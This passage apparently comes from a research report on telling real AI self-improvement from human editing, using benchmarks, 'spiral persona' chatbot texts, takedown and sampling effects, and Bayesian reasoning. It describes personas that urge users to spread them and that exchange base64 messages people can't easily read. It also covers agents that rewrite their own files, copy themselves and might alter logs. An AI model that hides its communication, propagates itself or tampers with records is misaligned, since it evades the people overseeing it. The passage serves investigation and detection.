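| No skills | 18.1% | 29.7% | 42.1% | 45.7% |
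| Skills selected by people | 34.9% | 53.0% | 53.1% | 54.1% |

For MiniMax, the newer model alone added 11.6 points and the skills alone added 16.8, but together they added 34.9, more than their sum. For Claude, the newer model alone added 3.6 points and the skills alone added 11.0, but together they added only 12.0. When the combined gain differs from the sum of the separate gains, there is no single correct way to divide the credit, so investigators should report all four scores, for the old and new models with and without the skills.

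The harness can change the outcome even more. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) tested five models in four harnesses on three sets of tasks. On one set, Claude Opus 5 scored 8 points higher than GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands but 30 points lower in a simpler harness called PI. Replacing Claude with GPT would therefore look like a regression in OpenHands but a large improvement in PI. If the harness has changed as well as the files and the model, investigators need to test all eight combinations of old and new versions.

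Investigators also need to keep the other conditions the same. *MedicalHarness* (2026) compared harnesses using the same tasks, exact model version, serving software, limit on how much text the model could read at once, and time limit. This may be impossible for a rented model, because investigators can't fill in half of the table if the provider has withdrawn the old version.

### Checking that the improvement is real

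An agent that edits its files after failing a task may learn only how to pass that task. Piao, Wang and Chen tested this in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026), using skills that a language model had written, most of them revised repeatedly after practice. Of the 21 skills that improved results on the practice tasks, 5 kept the whole gain on new tasks of the same kind, 13 kept part of it and 3 kept none.

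For example, one edit changed a skill's instruction from creating a summary file when a task required one to always creating one. Success on the practice tasks rose by 5 points, but success on new tasks fell by 5. By reading two finished skills, a language model could usually tell which would do better on new tasks. It was poor at predicting the effect of a single edit, so investigators can't judge an edit just by reading it.

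*Agent Plasticity* (2026) offers a good design for measuring self-improvement in the laboratory. The model's weights stay the same and each game starts with an empty conversation, so the agent can carry lessons forward only in files and tools it made itself. The researchers then test it on games it did not practise on. Gains often carried over only partly to harder conditions.

Investigators should also try the new files on more than one model, because a test on a single model can miss a real improvement. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes memory files that were developed with one model and then given unchanged to others. On customer-service tasks, the files raised the original model's score by 23.3 points and the smallest new model's by 13.4, but three larger models showed no measurable gain.

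None of these tests shows who wrote the files, and the files' quality is no longer a useful clue. In the *SkillsBench* experiments, agents scored 8 to 12 points lower with skills they had written themselves than with no skills. By October, *Skill∞* (2026) had reversed this result with an automatic method that repeatedly improves a skill. Its skills raised the success rate on the benchmark from 45.5% to 60.7%, while skills selected by people reached 56.4%.

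### Spiral personas

Some patterns of AI behavior spread without agents copying themselves. In 2025, people began posting texts online that made chatbots adopt a mystical character, often preoccupied with spirals, and other users pasted these texts into their own chatbots. The writer Adele Lopez documented these "spiral personas". The personas often encouraged their users to share the texts, so texts that persuaded more people to share them could become more common even if nobody had designed them to spread.

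The essay *Persona Parasitology* compares this process to the spread of parasites. It argues that the underlying pattern of information reproduces, while the persona is more like a symptom. A friendly persona could therefore belong to a pattern that spreads aggressively. On this view, drawing a family tree means comparing the shared texts instead of the personas they produce.

The essay makes several predictions that could help distinguish selection from deliberate design:

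- **Specialisation.** Different variants should emerge for different routes, such as long private relationships or posts on Reddit. If the personas still looked much the same in late 2026, this would be evidence against strong selection.
- **Stable useful features.** Features that help a persona spread, such as asking users to share it, should persist. Arbitrary ones, such as spiral symbols, should change more freely.
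- **Evasion.** If companies try to suppress the personas, less recognisable variants should appear within months.
- **Diverging harm.** Variants that depend on a long relationship with a user should become less harmful, while others may stay very harmful.

The second prediction also compares functional and neutral changes and has the same weakness. A spiral might look arbitrary but help followers recognise one another, so it would not be a safe baseline.

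It is now late 2026, but no one seems to have published counts of variants that could settle the first prediction. The evidence suggests decline rather than specialisation. A follow-up of the cases first recorded in 2025 found only about half still active that December. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model most associated with the personas, from ChatGPT in February 2026, and people who follow the phenomenon have reported few new cases since.

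These reports are informal, but they suggest that the personas depended heavily on one model, GPT-4o. Some had already spread to other models, so the texts could work elsewhere. If selection had been steadily improving the texts, more of them should have survived GPT-4o's withdrawal. But the decline had begun before then, so the withdrawal cannot fully explain it. Users may have lost interest.

The decline also makes the first prediction harder to test. *Persona Parasitology* warns that specialisation might take longer to appear if the phenomenon stayed small, because there would be fewer rounds of copying. Uniform personas in late 2026 would therefore be only weak evidence against selection.

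Evasion could come from reasoning as well as selection. Lopez found personas exchanging messages in base64, a standard encoding that people can't easily read, and a language model can think of this in one step. Selection would normally leave behind many less successful variants, so investigators should look for failed attempts. Finding none would be weak evidence of reasoning, though, because failed variants disappear quickly and people may never record them.

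### How takedowns and sampling imitate adaptation

A population can appear to adapt when none of its members has changed. Suppose there are 900 weak agents that succeed in 10% of their attacks and 100 strong ones that succeed in 40%. The average success rate is 13%. Defenders then remove 80% of the weak agents and 10% of the strong ones, leaving 180 weak and 90 strong. The average rises to 20%, although each surviving agent is as capable as before.

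Li found that the share of agents with regular, apparently autonomous timing rose from 9.2% around the time of Moltbook's 44-hour shutdown to 47.9% in the days after the restart. It is simpler to explain this rise by different agents being active than by the same agents becoming much more independent.

Li's paper is inconsistent about which agents returned first. It reports in one place that human-influenced agents did, and in another that autonomous agents resumed before people had re-engaged. Extending the observation period from ten days to fourteen lowered the autonomous share among the original agents by 4.7 points, because some that had seemed regular turned out not to be.

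Investigators can create a false trend by changing how they collect samples. If a security company replaces its easy honeypots with harder ones, the agents that get far enough to be identified will be more capable on average. After a report about an unusual agent, companies may also search for similar ones and send in many more samples from that lineage, which then appears to be growing.

Keeping some honeypots unchanged for the whole study would help to reveal such effects. Comparing each captured agent with its own parent on the same tests, instead of comparing monthly averages, would also help. In the takedown example, the monthly average rises by 7 points, but no agent does better than its parent. If children consistently outperform parents that run the same model, selection among unchanged agents cannot explain the improvement.

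### Why the files cannot identify the editor

Even when a child agent improves on its parent, a person may have made the change. Suppose a developer gives a coding model an agent's prompt and a log of the agent's failures, then asks for a better prompt. The agent could send the same model the same request. Both results would come from the same range of possible answers, and with the model's randomness turned off, they could be identical byte for byte.

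The file contains the model's answer but no reliable record of who asked for it. An author's name or a date in the file doesn't help much, because a person or an agent could write anything there.

As with retrained weights, better evidence has to come from outside the files, for example from the host's logs or the model provider's record of which account sent the request.

### Combining the evidence

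Bayes' rule shows how much each of these kinds of evidence can contribute. It multiplies the odds of an explanation before the evidence by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the explanation is true than if it is false.

Suppose a swap test has shown that an agent's new files really do improve its performance. Before looking at other evidence, investigators put the odds that the agent made the edits, and so improved itself, at 1 to 20. They then find two clues in its lineage. The edits build up gradually instead of arriving in batches, which they judge three times as likely with self-editing. The edits also continued during months without a relevant public release, which they judge twice as likely. The new odds are

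(1 ÷ 20) × 3 × 2 = 0.3

which is a probability of 0.3 ÷ 1.3, or about 23%. Self-improvement has become a serious possibility, but a human editor is still more likely.

The investigators then obtain the host's logs, which show the agent's own process rewriting the files, testing them and sending them to new copies while nobody was logged in. They estimate that such logs would appear in 90% of self-editing cases and 3% of other cases, a likelihood ratio of 30. The odds of self-editing rise from 0.3 to 0.3 × 30 = 9, which is a probability of 90%.

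The result depends on the starting odds. At odds of 1 to 200, the same evidence gives a probability of 3% before the logs and 47% after them. Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the clues are independent. Gradual edits will often continue between releases, so the second clue may add almost nothing to the first. Without the second clue, the original starting odds give a probability of 13% before the logs and 82% after them.

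The logs may be less reliable than the investigators think. A person could have scheduled the edits remotely, or the agent could have changed the record. If misleading logs turned up in 15% of other cases instead of 3%, their likelihood ratio would fall from 30 to 6, and the final probability in the original example would fall from 90% to 64%. Logs stored on a separate machine that the agent could not reach would therefore be much more valuable than logs from the captured disk.
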